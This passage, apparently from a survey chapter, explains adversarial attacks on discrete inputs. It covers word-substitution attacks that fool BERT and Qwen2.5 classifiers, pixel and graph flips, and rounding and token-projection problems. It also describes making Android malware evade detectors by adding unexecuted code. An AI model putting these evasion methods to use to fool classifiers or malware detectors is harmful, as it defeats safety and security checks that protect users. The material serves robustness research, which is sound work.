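One of the targets was BERT, a language model from Google, released in 2018, that researchers often adapt for classification. On single sentences from film reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words, using 166 queries per sentence. On full-length reviews, it cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing only 6.1% of the words, but it needed 1,134 queries per review.

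Jin and colleagues also used TextFooler on film-review sentences to attack a convolutional network of the same design as the one in Ebrahimi's word experiment, and its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 2.8%. TextFooler used only the model's scores but succeeded on 96% of sentences, compared with 2% for Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack, which had access to the whole model. The most likely reason is that TextFooler's limits are looser. It accepts more distant substitutes and changed about three words per sentence on average, while Ebrahimi and colleagues counted successes with one or two changes.

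Ranking the words saves queries by fixing in advance the order in which the attack replaces them. This order can be wrong because deleting a word may have a different effect from replacing it, and each swap can change the importance of the remaining words. When Kuleshov and colleagues attacked their gene classifier, its accuracy was 12.3% if they ranked positions first and 8.9% if they reconsidered every position at each step.

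### Genetic search

Unlike greedy search, genetic search can accept a swap that looks harmful to the attack at first, because it maintains a population of altered texts and combines them. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, store each member of the population as a list of swaps. Each new member takes swaps at random from two parents, and the search is more likely to choose parents that are close to fooling the classifier. A mutation then picks a word at random, finds replacements that suit the surrounding words, and adds the one that moves the prediction furthest. In the earlier example, one parent might contain A and the other B, and their offspring could contain both.

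The genetic attack reduced BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 84.2% to 19.5%. BAE, an older attack that masks a word and uses BERT to fill the gap, reduced it to 36.5%. The genetic attack was much less effective on AG News, where accuracy fell from 95.1% to 73.2%.

The genetic attack changed 20.7% of the words in the film-review sentences, against 13.7% for BAE, and it placed no limit on similarity or part of speech. Some of its gain probably comes from this larger perturbation set, so these figures don't show that genetic search itself is better. Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Bangla, where BAE succeeded in 54.2% of attacks and word substitution was more effective than attacks that rewrote whole sentences under stricter limits on meaning.

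### When the attacker sees only the label

All these methods use gradients or scores to tell whether a failed edit still brought the classifier closer to a wrong label. An attacker who sees only the label usually sees the same one after each edit. Many label-only attacks therefore start with a heavily altered text that already has the wrong label, then restore as much of the original as they can while keeping the wrong label.

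PivotAttack instead starts from the original text and looks for a small "pivot set", a group of words that keeps the label unchanged when the attacker randomly alters the rest. If the label survives 95 of 100 such alterations, the set's estimated stability is 95%. The attack adds one word at a time until the estimate passes a threshold, then replaces the words in the set with near-synonyms. In one film-review sentence, keeping "great" alone was not enough to hold the label, but keeping "great" and "character" was. To reduce the total number of queries, the attack uses more of them on the leading candidates and on those that might still overtake them.

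Liang and colleagues allowed 100 queries per text. Their targets included BERT and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model. Against BERT, their attack succeeded on 47.5% of film-review sentences, compared with 41.3% for the best of seven rival attacks. Against a version of Qwen2.5 that they had trained for each task, it succeeded on 32.1% of film-review sentences, 46.2% of Yahoo questions and 3.9% of Yelp reviews.

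PivotAttack's 9.7% success rate against BERT on Yelp is weak evidence that the classifier is robust. Yelp reviews in Jin's experiments average 152 words, so 100 queries wouldn't be enough to delete each word of an average review once. TextFooler, which used scores and an average of 827 queries, reduced BERT's accuracy on Yelp from 97.0% to 6.6%.

PivotAttack succeeded on 93.5% of Yahoo questions against a Qwen2.5 classifier that had not been trained for the task. All seven rival attacks also succeeded on more than 82%, which suggests that almost any method could easily change this classifier's answers. The pivot set contributes modestly to PivotAttack's success. When Liang and colleagues replaced it with random words, the success rate against an older network fell from 50.6% to 46% on film-review sentences.

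Three of the attacks share a target, BERT on film-review sentences, though each team used its own trained copy:

| Attack | Attacker sees | Queries per sentence | Result | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (Jin and colleagues) | Scores | 166 on average | Accuracy 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Genetic search (Singh and colleagues) | Scores | 133 on average | Accuracy 84.2% → 19.5% | 20.7% |
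| PivotAttack (Liang and colleagues) | Label only | At most 100 | 47.5% of attacks succeed | 5.9% |

### Replaced pixels and flipped edges

The same methods apply when the attacker may replace a few pixels. A greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 positions with 255 alternative values each, or 2.55 million possible single-pixel changes. As in HotFlip, the attacker can rank these changes using one gradient. If a pixel has value x between 0 and 1 and its gradient g is positive, raising it to 1 increases the loss by about g(1 − x). If g is negative, lowering the pixel to 0 increases the loss by about |g|x. Raising a pixel from 0.9 to 1 with a gradient of 2 therefore increases the loss by about 0.2, while raising a pixel from 0.1 to 1 with a gradient of 1 increases it by about 0.9. The second pixel is the better choice despite its smaller gradient because its value can rise by 0.9 rather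 than 0.1.

Carlini and Wagner remove pixels from the attack instead of adding them. They start with a small L2 change to all the pixels, restore the pixel that contributes least, and repeat until the attack no longer works.

An edge between two nodes in a graph is either present (1) or absent (0), and a flip adds or removes it. *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input* (Ebrahimi, 2019) treats texts and graphs together because both require optimisation over discrete choices. Adding an absent edge should raise the loss by 0.4 if the loss gradient for that edge is 0.4, and removing an existing edge should raise it by 0.6 if the gradient is −0.6.

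A graph of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs of nodes, and an attacker can flip a pair by adding or removing the link between them. Three flips allow about 2 × 10¹⁶ altered graphs, but greedy search tries only about 1.5 million because it chooses one flip at a time. A limit on the total number of flips may be too loose, since an attacker could use them all on one node and leave it with a conspicuous number of links.

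Kuleshov and colleagues test a different kind of graph change. They set the distance between two graphs to zero if one is only a renumbering of the other, and report that such changes reduced accuracy on one set of protein graphs from 65.4% to 30.1%. However, they describe permuting the rows of the adjacency matrix, the table that records which nodes share an edge. Renumbering the nodes would also permute the columns in the same way. Permuting the rows alone usually produces a different graph, so it is unclear whether these examples satisfy the paper's own rule.

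### The linear classifier again

In the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, a few large changes can lower the score as much as many small ones. Shifting every input by 8/255 lowered the score by about 0.96, given an average absolute weight of 0.01. If every weight has this size and the attacker can instead move a few inputs across the full range from 0 to 1, each change lowers the score by 0.01. Matching the effect of the small shift then takes 97 changes, or about 3% of the inputs, which could all belong to 33 pixels in a colour image.

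The number of changes needed depends on the starting values. An input at 0.5 can move only halfway across the range, so an all-grey image would need 193 changes. The number also depends on how evenly the classifier spreads its weights. If 100 of the weights are 0.1 and the rest are smaller, so that the average is still 0.01, ten changes across the full range are enough. The effect of the small shift stays the same because it depends only on the average weight. Two classifiers can therefore be equally vulnerable to faint noise even though one can be fooled with about a tenth as many large changes as the other.

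### An early test across text and genes

Kuleshov and colleagues designed one algorithm to work for any discrete input. At each step, it tries every permitted change of one symbol and keeps the b best results. It stops when the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9, when half of the symbols have changed, or when no permitted change remains. Only the list of permitted changes differs between domains.

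Their best-known targets were LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry information forward. The gene classifier whose accuracy fell to 8.9% was an LSTM. On Yelp reviews, an LSTM's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 33.2% with about a tenth of the words changed.

As with the spam messages, random changes did almost no harm to the Yelp classifier, leaving its accuracy at 94.5%. The control was less clear for one model on news articles. The accuracy of naive Bayes, a simple linear classifier, fell from 90.7% to 84.0% under random changes and to 51.0% under attack. Kuleshov and colleagues report no random control for the genes.

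The adversarial examples transferred only weakly between models. Texts that reduced the Yelp LSTM's accuracy to 33.2% lowered a word-level convolutional network's accuracy from 94.2% on unaltered reviews to 85.2%, and a character-level network's from 94.9% to 91.0%.

### Can chance correlations explain it?

Kuleshov and colleagues propose a cause of adversarial examples that is specific to discrete inputs. In a limited set of reviews, "definitely" might appear more often in positive ones by chance. A classifier learns to treat the word as evidence of a positive review, and an attacker can exploit this by replacing "certainly" with "definitely". Larger vocabularies contain more of these chance correlations.

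They measure a word's apparent leaning by the logarithm of its frequency in one class divided by its frequency in the other. For a neutral word the true value is 0. If the word is rare and should appear about n times in each class, their analysis implies that chance gives the measured value a standard deviation of about

σ = √(2/n).

Among V neutral words, the expected number that lean towards a given class by more than a threshold γ is

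V × (1 − Φ(γ/σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Take 50,000 neutral words that should each appear 10 times per class. Then σ is 0.45, and about 3,000 of them will seem at least twice as common in the attacker's chosen class. If each should appear 1,000 times, σ is 0.045 and practically none will.

Small chance differences in word counts can add up to a successful attack. Suppose a text contains 90 neutral words and 10 informative ones, which together favour the correct label by 5. An attacker who can make ten swaps needs to gain 0.5 from each. If every neutral word has eight neutral synonyms, and each of these words is expected to appear 10 times per class, about 77 of the 90 words will have a synonym that gives this gain. If the expected count is 1,000 per class, almost none of the 90 will have one.

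The argument is sound for simple linear models, but the paper's own results suggest that it explains only part of the damage. It predicts that more training data should help. The Yelp classifiers had about 560,000 training reviews and the news classifiers about 5,300 articles, so chance leanings should be roughly ten times larger in the news data for equally common words. Yet the attacked LSTM's accuracy was similar, at 33.2% on Yelp and 30.0% on news. The word-level convolutional network was far more accurate under attack on news, at 79.6% against 34.5%. (The tasks and text lengths also differ, so this is only a rough test.)

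The weak transfer also counts against the explanation. All the Yelp models were trained on the same reviews, which contained the same accidental patterns. If these patterns were the main cause, examples made for one model should transfer better to the others, unless each network learns different ones.

The gene results are the hardest to explain by chance. Changing about 5% of the letters cut naive Bayes's accuracy from 88.5% to 8.7%. The model used 256 features, the counts of every possible four-letter string, and had 100,000 training sequences. If the average sequence had 100 letters, each string would appear about 20,000 times per class and σ would be 0.01. Changing 5% of the letters in such a sequence would alter at most 20 strings. Even if every one went from the lowest likely chance value to the highest, the total shift would be little more than 1. Reaching the attack's target of 90%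 confidence in the wrong label takes a shift of at least 2.2.

A real difference between the classes better explains why this attack works. The negative examples were mouse gene sequences in which Kuleshov and colleagues had replaced half the letters at random. Real genes use some codons more often than others for the same amino acid, and random replacement weakens that preference. An attacker who swaps common codons for rare ones keeps the protein the same but makes the sequence look more like the randomized examples. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that some symbols may differ between classes for genuine reasons, and that an attacker can exploit those differences too.

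## When a continuous solution is turned into a valid input

An attacker can search among real numbers, where gradients are most useful, and convert the result to a valid input at the end. The converted input may no longer fool the classifier, a problem called the discretization problem. For images, conversion means rounding each pixel to a whole level, and attackers can usually avoid the loss of effect. For text, it means replacing vectors with words, which often removes the effect entirely. Attackers who swap words or flip graph edges directly don't need this conversion, because they work with valid inputs throughout.

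### Rounding an image

In *DMS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list JPEG, PNG and BMP as image formats that store pixel values as whole numbers, usually from 0 to 255. TIFF, RAW and OpenEXR files can hold fractions, but few AI systems use them.

Suppose one colour channel of a pixel starts at 130. If an attack raises it by 0.4 of a level, the result rounds back to 130. Rounding removes every change smaller than half a level, or about 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale. A budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to 8 levels, so the channel can take 17 whole values, from 122 to 138. Rounding moves a value by at most half a level, which is a sixteenth of that budget.

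Some programs drop the fraction instead of rounding, which treats increases and decreases differently. If a channel starts at 130, adding 0.9 gives 130.9, which becomes 130, but subtracting 0.1 gives 129.9, which becomes 129.

Rounding can make an attack fail on the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.01. Moving every input by one level in the most harmful direction lowers the score by 0.12. An image with a score of 0.05 needs a shift of 0.42 levels to change class, which rounds to zero. An image with a score of 0.15 needs 1.25 levels, which rounds to 1 and leaves the score just above zero. Both images still have whole-number adversarial examples, at a shift of one level for the first and two for the second. An attack that fails after rounding may therefore have failed only because of the particular continuous solution the attacker chose.

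Rounding can also undo a much larger change if the altered image is just across the boundary between classes. If the rounding errors are unrelated to the classifier's weights, they mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.0006. This shift hardly matters if the attack has pushed the score to −0.5, but if the attack stopped at −0.0001, the rounded image has about a 44% chance of returning to the correct class.

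Minimum-distance attacks are vulnerable to rounding because they make the change as small as possible and stop near the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely affected the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1, or about 25 levels, but they couldn't ignore it for their own smaller changes. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding. They expected rounding to do only slight damage, and where it spoiled a solution, they could repair it with a greedy search over nearby whole-number images.

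That expectation is reasonable for small images and much less so for large ones. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, changes each pixel by 4.6 levels. Spread over the 150,528 inputs of a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the same L2 change alters each input by only a third of a level, so rounding removes the entire change.

### How much the published attacks lost

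*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, the 2019 study that distinguished "real" from "integer" adversarial examples, measured how much discretization weakens attacks. It treats an image classifier as a normalizer, which converts whole-number pixels to the scale the network expects, followed by the network itself. Most attacks target only the network, so they can produce an input that the normalizer would never produce from an image file.

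The study examined 35 published methods and found that 34 of them searched among real numbers. Five of these took rounding into account, and the study classed the other 29 as affected. It then ran 20 public tools with their default settings, converted the resulting images to whole numbers, and tested them again. Fourteen tools lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half. Some of the results were:

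| Tool | Kind of attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | Smallest change | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | Smallest change | 100% | 23% |
| DBA | Label only, moves back towards the original image | 100% | 28% |
| NES-PGD | PGD with gradients estimated from queries | 100% | 53% |
| Basic iterative method | Repeated steps of whole levels | 100% | 100% |
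| Fast gradient sign method | One large step | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| MIPVerify | Exact search, used to verify networks | 42% | 0% |

The fall from 100% to 10% is the largest in percentage points, but MIPVerify lost all of its successes. The tools ran on different networks, and the last two attacked MNIST digits while the others attacked ImageNet photographs. The table is therefore not a fair ranking of the tools, and the study warns against such comparisons.

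These results describe the default settings of software available in 2019. The 10% figure comes from 100 photographs and one network. It shows what could happen to someone who ran the public code and saved the images, but it doesn't overturn Carlini and Wagner's published success rates, which already included rounding. The study found several users on the code-sharing site GitHub asking why their adversarial examples had stopped working once saved.

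Ordinary PGD was not among the study's 20 tools, but the study lists it as affected in theory because its random starting point puts pixels between valid levels. At a budget of 8/255, rounding should usually undo few of its successes, since the rounding error is much smaller than the perturbation and PGD isn't designed to stop near the decision boundary. NES-PGD lost nearly half its successes, partly because it adjusts its step size during the attack. It did better when the researchers turned that feature off.

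### Keeping the search on whole numbers

The simplest way to avoid rounding loss is to start from an image with whole-number pixels and change them in steps of whole levels. The basic iterative method does this, which explains why it had no loss. The fast gradient sign method had a tiny loss at ε = 0.3 because 0.3 is 76.5 levels. When the researchers changed ε to 76/255, the loss disappeared.

Later processing can make such an attack fail after rounding. By default, Foolbox, a popular collection of attack programs, ran a binary search after the basic iterative method to find the boundary between the original image and the adversarial one. The search made the change smaller but left pixel values between the allowed levels. With the search, rounding undid 90% of the attack's successes, compared with none for the original version.

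The budget should be a whole number of levels too. A budget of 0.031 is 7.9 levels, so it permits a change of at most 7 whole levels. An attack that uses the full budget and then rounds will change some pixels by 8 levels, slightly more than the threat model allows.

An attacker can also make the solution more likely to still work after rounding, for instance by requiring the classifier to be more confident in the wrong label. This helped Carlini and Wagner's attack in the 2019 tests but didn't help ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries. Among the 14 affected tools, only the fast gradient sign method could avoid the problem through its settings. Three others could reduce it, but only with a more visible change or more queries, and the remaining ten could not avoid or reduce it.

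All these remedies assume that the attacker knows how the system scales its pixels. One system may map the levels 0 to 255 onto the range from 0 to 1, and another onto the range from −1 to 1. A step of 0.01 is then 2.55 levels in the first system but 1.28 in the second. An attacker who uploads image files doesn't need to know the scaling, because the system applies it, but can test only images with whole-number pixel values. Several attacks described as black-box sent fractional values straight to the network. The 2019 study argues that they should count as grey-box, since they depend on details that an outsider wouldn't have.

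Searching whole-number images directly avoids the rounding problem. The study's attack does this using only the probabilities that the classifier returns. It sorts the images it has tried into good and bad ones, learns which parts of the search space contain the good ones, and concentrates its search there. The researchers report success rates close to 100% on MNIST and ImageNet. The attack also fooled the winning defence from a 2017 competition every time. So whole-number pixels did little to protect these classifiers, even though rounding had defeated many earlier attacks.

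In 2024, Zhu and colleagues again found that saving images in common formats noticeably weakened attacks. They were especially concerned with attackers who build an adversarial example on one model, save it as a file and send it to another. Their remedy uses the gradient to choose which way to round. If a pixel is at 130.4 and a higher value would raise the loss, it becomes 131, although ordinary rounding would give 130. In the linear classifier, each rounding error then helps the attacker. If the errors average half a level, they lower the score by a further 0.06, about a hundred times the typical effect of ordinary rounding.

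A gradient is reliable only for small movements, so Zhu and colleagues add a second method for images on which the first fails. It tries raising and lowering every pixel by one level, then keeps the changes only for the pixels that seem to contribute most to the error. They tested both methods with 14 attacks on ten models and report that the methods preserved more of the attacks' success than rounding to the nearest level, rounding up or dropping the fraction. Their claim that existing attacks could not avoid the loss is too strong, because six of the 20 tools in the 2019 study had lost nothing.

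### From a vector back to a word

For text, the gaps between valid inputs are much larger compared with the changes researchers usually allow. A language model has a table with one embedding for each token in its vocabulary. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the L∞ distance from each token's embedding to its nearest neighbour in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT with 30,522 tokens. The closest two tokens are 0.030 apart, and the median distance is 0.106. For 80% of tokens, the distance is between 0.072 and 0.134.

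The experiments prove properties of the model over a ball around a text's embeddings, using radii of 0.001 to 0.002. At a radius of 0.002, the ball around a token contains no other token, so the original is the only real text in the perturbation set. The nearest other token is 15 times the radius away for the closest pair and 53 times for a typical token. By contrast, for an image with a budget of 8/255, the next valid pixel value is only an eighth of the budget away.

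Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their threat model covers continuous perturbations, not word substitutions. A larger radius wouldn't make it a model of word substitutions. At a radius of 0.030, the ball around one token of the closest pair would just reach the other, but most tokens would still have no other token in their balls. At 0.106, about half the tokens would have a neighbour within reach, but that neighbour might not be a synonym, and nearly all the other points in the ball would still not correspond to any token.

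The most direct way to turn a vector v into text is nearest-token projection, which selects the token t whose embedding e(t) is closest:

t* = the token t that minimises ‖v − e(t)‖.

If an attack moves a token's embedding by less than half the distance to the nearest other token's embedding, projection returns the original token. In BERT-tiny, half the smallest distance between two token embeddings is 0.015, more than seven times the largest radius tested. If distance is measured in L∞, every perturbation tested therefore projects back to the original text.

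Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, observed the same thing in Llama 3.2 3B, an open language model with about three billion parameters. They perturbed the embeddings of texts from six tasks with a single gradient step and an L2 budget of 0.1 for the whole text, then replaced each perturbed vector with the token whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to it. No token changed in any task, or came close to changing, because the original token's cosine similarity was always at least 0.07 higher than any other token's.

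Perturbations that leave every token unchanged when converted back to text can still lower a model's performance when applied directly to its embeddings. When Liu and colleagues attacked the embeddings of a model trained on the six tasks in turn, its average score fell from 53.2 to 32.3. This score combines accuracy on four classification tasks with a measure of word overlap on two writing tasks. The test of recovered tokens used a one-step attack, so the two results may not concern the same perturbations. But an attacker who had to type the text would have gained nothing from the perturbations in the recovery test, because the tokens stayed the same.

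### When the nearest word is the wrong one

A larger perturbation may project to a new token and still fail. Suppose that a model represents each word by two numbers, a and b, and labels a one-word review as positive if 0.3 + 0.5a + b is above zero. The attacker starts from "good" and finds a vector that the model labels as negative:

| Point | Embedding (a, b) | Score | Distance from the attacker's vector |
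|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | (1.0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attacker's vector | (0.66, −0.68) | −0.05 | 0 |
| "great" | (1.2, −0.5) | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| "decent" | (0, −0.5) | −0.20 | 0.68 |

Projection chooses "great" because it is the nearest word, but "great" has a positive score, so the attack fails. "Decent" would have succeeded, but it is slightly farther away. A word's distance from the vector does not determine which side of the decision boundary the word is on.

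HotFlip's gradient estimate from the previous section avoids this mistake because it compares the available substitutes directly. If it were applied to whole words, the estimated drop in score would be 0.4 for "great" and 1.0 for "decent". These estimates are exact here because the model is linear.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same failure in language models that write out their reasoning. These models generate text, so the result isn't direct evidence about classifiers, but the conversion step is the same. An optimised vector disrupted one model's answers to all 50 test problems. After projection to the nearest tokens, the attack's loss generally returned to its level before optimisation. The distance to the nearest token was often greater than the error the attack could tolerate. Adding random noise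 or projecting repeatedly during the search didn't fully solve the problem.

### Blending words during the search

Instead of letting the vector move anywhere, an attacker can restrict it to blends of real words. This is called a relaxation, because it replaces a choice among separate options with a continuous range that includes them. Each position in the text gets a probability distribution over the vocabulary. If token j has probability πⱼ and embedding eⱼ, the model receives the weighted average

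π₁e₁ + π₂e₂ + … + π_V e_V,

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The attacker can follow the gradient to adjust the probabilities, and at the end chooses the likeliest token at each position or draws one at random.

For a linear classifier, a blend can fool the model only if at least one of the blended words would too, because the blend's score is the average of the words' scores. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network. Suppose a model represents each word by a single number and gives the correct label exactly when the square of that number is above 0.5. Words at 1 and −1 both get the correct label, but an equal blend of them lies at 0 and gets the wrong one, so the attack fails once the blend is replaced with either word.

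The Gumbel-softmax method reduces this problem by making the blends resemble single words. For each token it draws a random number uⱼ between 0 and 1 and computes Gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), which is called Gumbel noise. The weight of token j in the blend is then

yⱼ = exp((log πⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((log πₖ + Gₖ)/τ),

where τ is a positive number called the temperature. As τ approaches 0, nearly all the weight goes to one token, and each token wins as often as its probability πⱼ indicates.

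If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their weights without noise are 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, and about 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.1. The first token would then always have the larger weight. Adding noise gives the second token the larger weight in 40% of draws, so the search also tests how the model responds to that token.

At a high temperature, the gradient is smooth, but the model receives blends that no text can produce. At a low temperature, the model receives something close to real words, but the weights barely respond to most small changes in probability and occasionally jump. Attackers often start with a high temperature and lower it during the search.

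Even at a low temperature, an attack that works on blended tokens can fail when a single token replaces each blend, because the model's output may depend on the last 2% of the blend, which the final text leaves out. Choosing each word separately can also break up a combination that the attack needs. If one position is evenly split between "not" and "very", and the next between "good" and "bad", random draws produce all four pairs equally often, so an attack that depends on "not bad" gets it only a quarter of the time. A success rate measured on the blends therefore overstates what an attacker can achieve with text, and the experiment has to test the final words.

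### Image models that convert pixels into tokens

Some recent image models convert continuous values to discrete ones internally. A discrete image tokenizer turns an image into a short sequence of tokens, which another network can process much like text. An encoder first computes a series of vectors from the image. The tokenizer then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook, and uses that entry's number as the token. This is also nearest-token projection, but the model performs it after the attacker has changed the pixels within a norm bound.

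In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) tested whether this step removes small perturbations, as rounding removes changes of less than half a level. They used TiTok, a tokenizer that represents each image by 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192. Their attack uses no labels and searches for pixel changes that move the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their original positions, measured before the tokenizer snaps them to the codebook.

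They ran the attack on 500 ImageNet photographs and counted the changed tokens separately for attacks that did and didn't fool the model built on the tokenizer. The average counts, out of 128, were:

| Model and budget | Tokens changed when the attack succeeded | Tokens changed when the attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, 2/255 | 124.5 | 76.8 |
| Base model, 2/255 | 122.8 | 118.3 |
| Small model, 4/255 | 127.4 | 125.4 |
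| Base model, 4/255 | 127.0 | 126.0 |

At 4/255, even the failed attacks changed about 98% of the tokens. The paper's summary mentions only these higher counts, 125 and 126 tokens. At 2/255, failed attacks on the small model changed 60% of the tokens, so the number of changes is somewhat related to success there. In the other three cases, successful and failed attacks differed by fewer than five tokens. All these counts come from optimised noise, so they don't show how many tokens random noise of the same size would change.

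A changed token does not necessarily lead to a wrong label, because a token's number only identifies a codebook entry, and the new entry's value may be close to the old one. Suppose that two entries lie at 0.50 and 0.52. An encoder output that moves from 0.509 to 0.511 crosses the midpoint and gets a different token, but the value passed to the next network changes by only 0.02. If the entries were at 0 and 1, a similarly small movement across the midpoint would change the value by a full unit. Both cases add one to the count of changed tokens. The next network also combines information from all 128 positions, so the correct label may still have the highest score after many small changes.

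Which changes are made matters more than how many. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, the small model classified 86.0% of unaltered images correctly. At 2/255, the label-free attack reduced accuracy to 70.7%, while AutoAttack, which optimises directly for a wrong label, reduced it to 2.6%. The tokenizer therefore gave the classifier no real protection, even though most label-free attacks at that budget failed.

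Bhagwatkar and colleagues had to adjust AutoAttack to work with the tokenizer. Snapping to the codebook has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a small change in the input usually leads to the same entry. They therefore ignored the snapping step when computing the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues had done with similar steps in earlier defences.

They also compared ways of measuring how far the attack had moved an image. When they measured the distance between vectors before snapping, the label-free attack left the small model with 37.8% accuracy at 4/255. When they measured it between codebook entries after snapping, accuracy was 50.2%. The continuous distance changes as a vector moves towards the edge of its codebook cell, while the discrete distance stays the same until the vector crosses that edge.

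Snapping can erase a perturbation if the encoder's vectors hardly move. After the researchers trained the encoder on perturbed images, the label-free attack changed no tokens on average in most of their tests. When no tokens change, the next network receives the same input and gives the same answer.

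## Changes to programs, network traffic, tables and physical objects

Rounding a pixel or choosing the nearest token always gives an attacker a valid image or text, even if it no longer fools the classifier. A malware detector usually works on a list of numbers computed from a program, and no comparable step turns an altered list back into a program. An attacker who finds a list that evades the detector still has to write a program that produces it, and such a program may not exist.

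### From an object to its features and back

The feature map φ turns an object z in the problem space into a vector x = φ(z) in the feature space. Suppose a detector describes a program by the number of functions it contains and the number of lines in its longest function. A program with functions of 10, 25 and 40 lines has the vector (3, 40).

This feature map isn't invertible, because some vectors come from many programs and others from none. Many programs share the vector (3, 40), so an attacker can't tell from it which program to write. No program has the vector (0, 40), because a program without functions can't have a 40-line function, and none has (2.6, 40), because the number of functions must be whole. An attack that adjusts the two numbers freely can easily end at a vector that no program has. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML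 Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the task of getting from an altered vector to a real object the inverse feature-mapping problem.

In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied a type of model that a commercial antivirus product uses. They report that gradient-based changes rarely correspond to feasible programs. They say their model maps different inputs to different vectors, while Pierazzi and colleagues say that most feature maps don't. Both groups say that many vectors correspond to no object.

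An attacker doesn't need an inverse of φ if φ is differentiable, which means that a small change to the object changes the features by a small, predictable amount. An image network computes its internal features from pixels in this way, so the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to each pixel. But programs change only in discrete steps, such as the addition of a whole function call. The attacker has to edit actual programs and recompute their features, and can use the gradient only to guide which edits to try.

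### Four constraints on a real edit

Pierazzi and colleagues argue that anyone who designs an attack on real objects should state four constraints:

- Available transformations are the edits that the attacker can make. An attacker may be able to add code to a program, for example, but not remove any.
- Preserved semantics covers what the altered object must still do. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the paper defines equivalence by a set of tests that both versions must pass.
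- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. This usually takes human judges.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives whatever automatic steps come before the classifier, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

A single norm bound usually stands in for both semantics and plausibility in images, but in software these are separate requirements, and neither limits the amount of change very strictly. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe malware as having hard constraints on function but only soft ones on the number of modifications, since an altered program does not need to resemble the original.

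Some attacks look stronger than they are because they don't satisfy the preprocessing constraint. One earlier attack on Android detectors only added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The app still worked, but a tool that deletes unused permissions would undo the attack. An attack on a PDF detector succeeded partly because the detector used the presence of font objects to judge whether a file was malicious. A defender who notices this can stop using that feature.

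### Side-effect features

A real edit often changes more features than the attacker intended, because a working component needs other components around it. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features and write them as a vector η. If the attacker wants to add δ to the features x, the altered object z′ has the features

φ(z′) = x + δ + η.

A malware detector might use four yes-or-no features: a map display, permission to use the phone's location, network access and text messaging. Their weights are −0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, and the detector labels an app malicious if the total is above zero. An app that only sends text messages has x = (0, 0, 0, 1) and a score of 0.7. Adding only a map display is the perturbation δ = (1, 0, 0, 0), which lowers the score to −0.2, so the attack works in the feature space.

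A map that works also needs location permission and network access, so η = (0, 1, 1, 0). The real app therefore has the features

(0, 0, 0, 1) + (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

and a score of 0.5, and the detector still labels it malicious. Side effects can also help the attacker. If the weight on location permission were −0.4 instead of 0.4, the real app would score −0.3, which is lower than the attacker had planned. The same edit can also have different side effects in different apps. One that already has network access gains only the location permission.

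Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists, because any real object that fools the classifier has a feature vector that fools it too. The proof assumes that the feature-space constraints are no stricter than the real ones. If an experiment allows changes to only three features and a real attacker can change thirty, failing to find an adversarial vector is little evidence that the real attacker would fail.

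If an attacker knows how to change any feature by any permitted amount without affecting the others, an attack in feature space guarantees that a corresponding attack on the real object exists. Software rarely meets this condition, but Pierazzi and colleagues say images do, because an attacker can set each pixel separately.

### The Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their approach on DREBIN, a detector of malicious Android apps. DREBIN checks an app for many components, such as permissions and web addresses, and adds up the learned weights of those it finds. A hardened version, Sec-SVM, limits the size of each weight, so an attacker has to change more components to alter the result.

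The data consisted of 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. The test set was a random sample of about a third of these apps and included 5,952 malicious ones. Without any attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of the malicious apps (90%) and Sec-SVM, its hardened version, detected 4,108 (69%).

The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector but could only add code to malicious apps. The added code came from harmless apps and never ran, so the malicious behaviour stayed the same. The researchers also checked that the altered apps installed and started on a simulated phone, although such a check can't cover everything an app does. Low-confidence attacks only had to cross the decision boundary, while high-confidence attacks had to reach a score typical of harmless apps.

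| Detector | Attack | Apps altered without a software error | Share of those that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Low confidence | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN | High confidence | 85% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Low confidence | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | High confidence | 73.3% | 100% |

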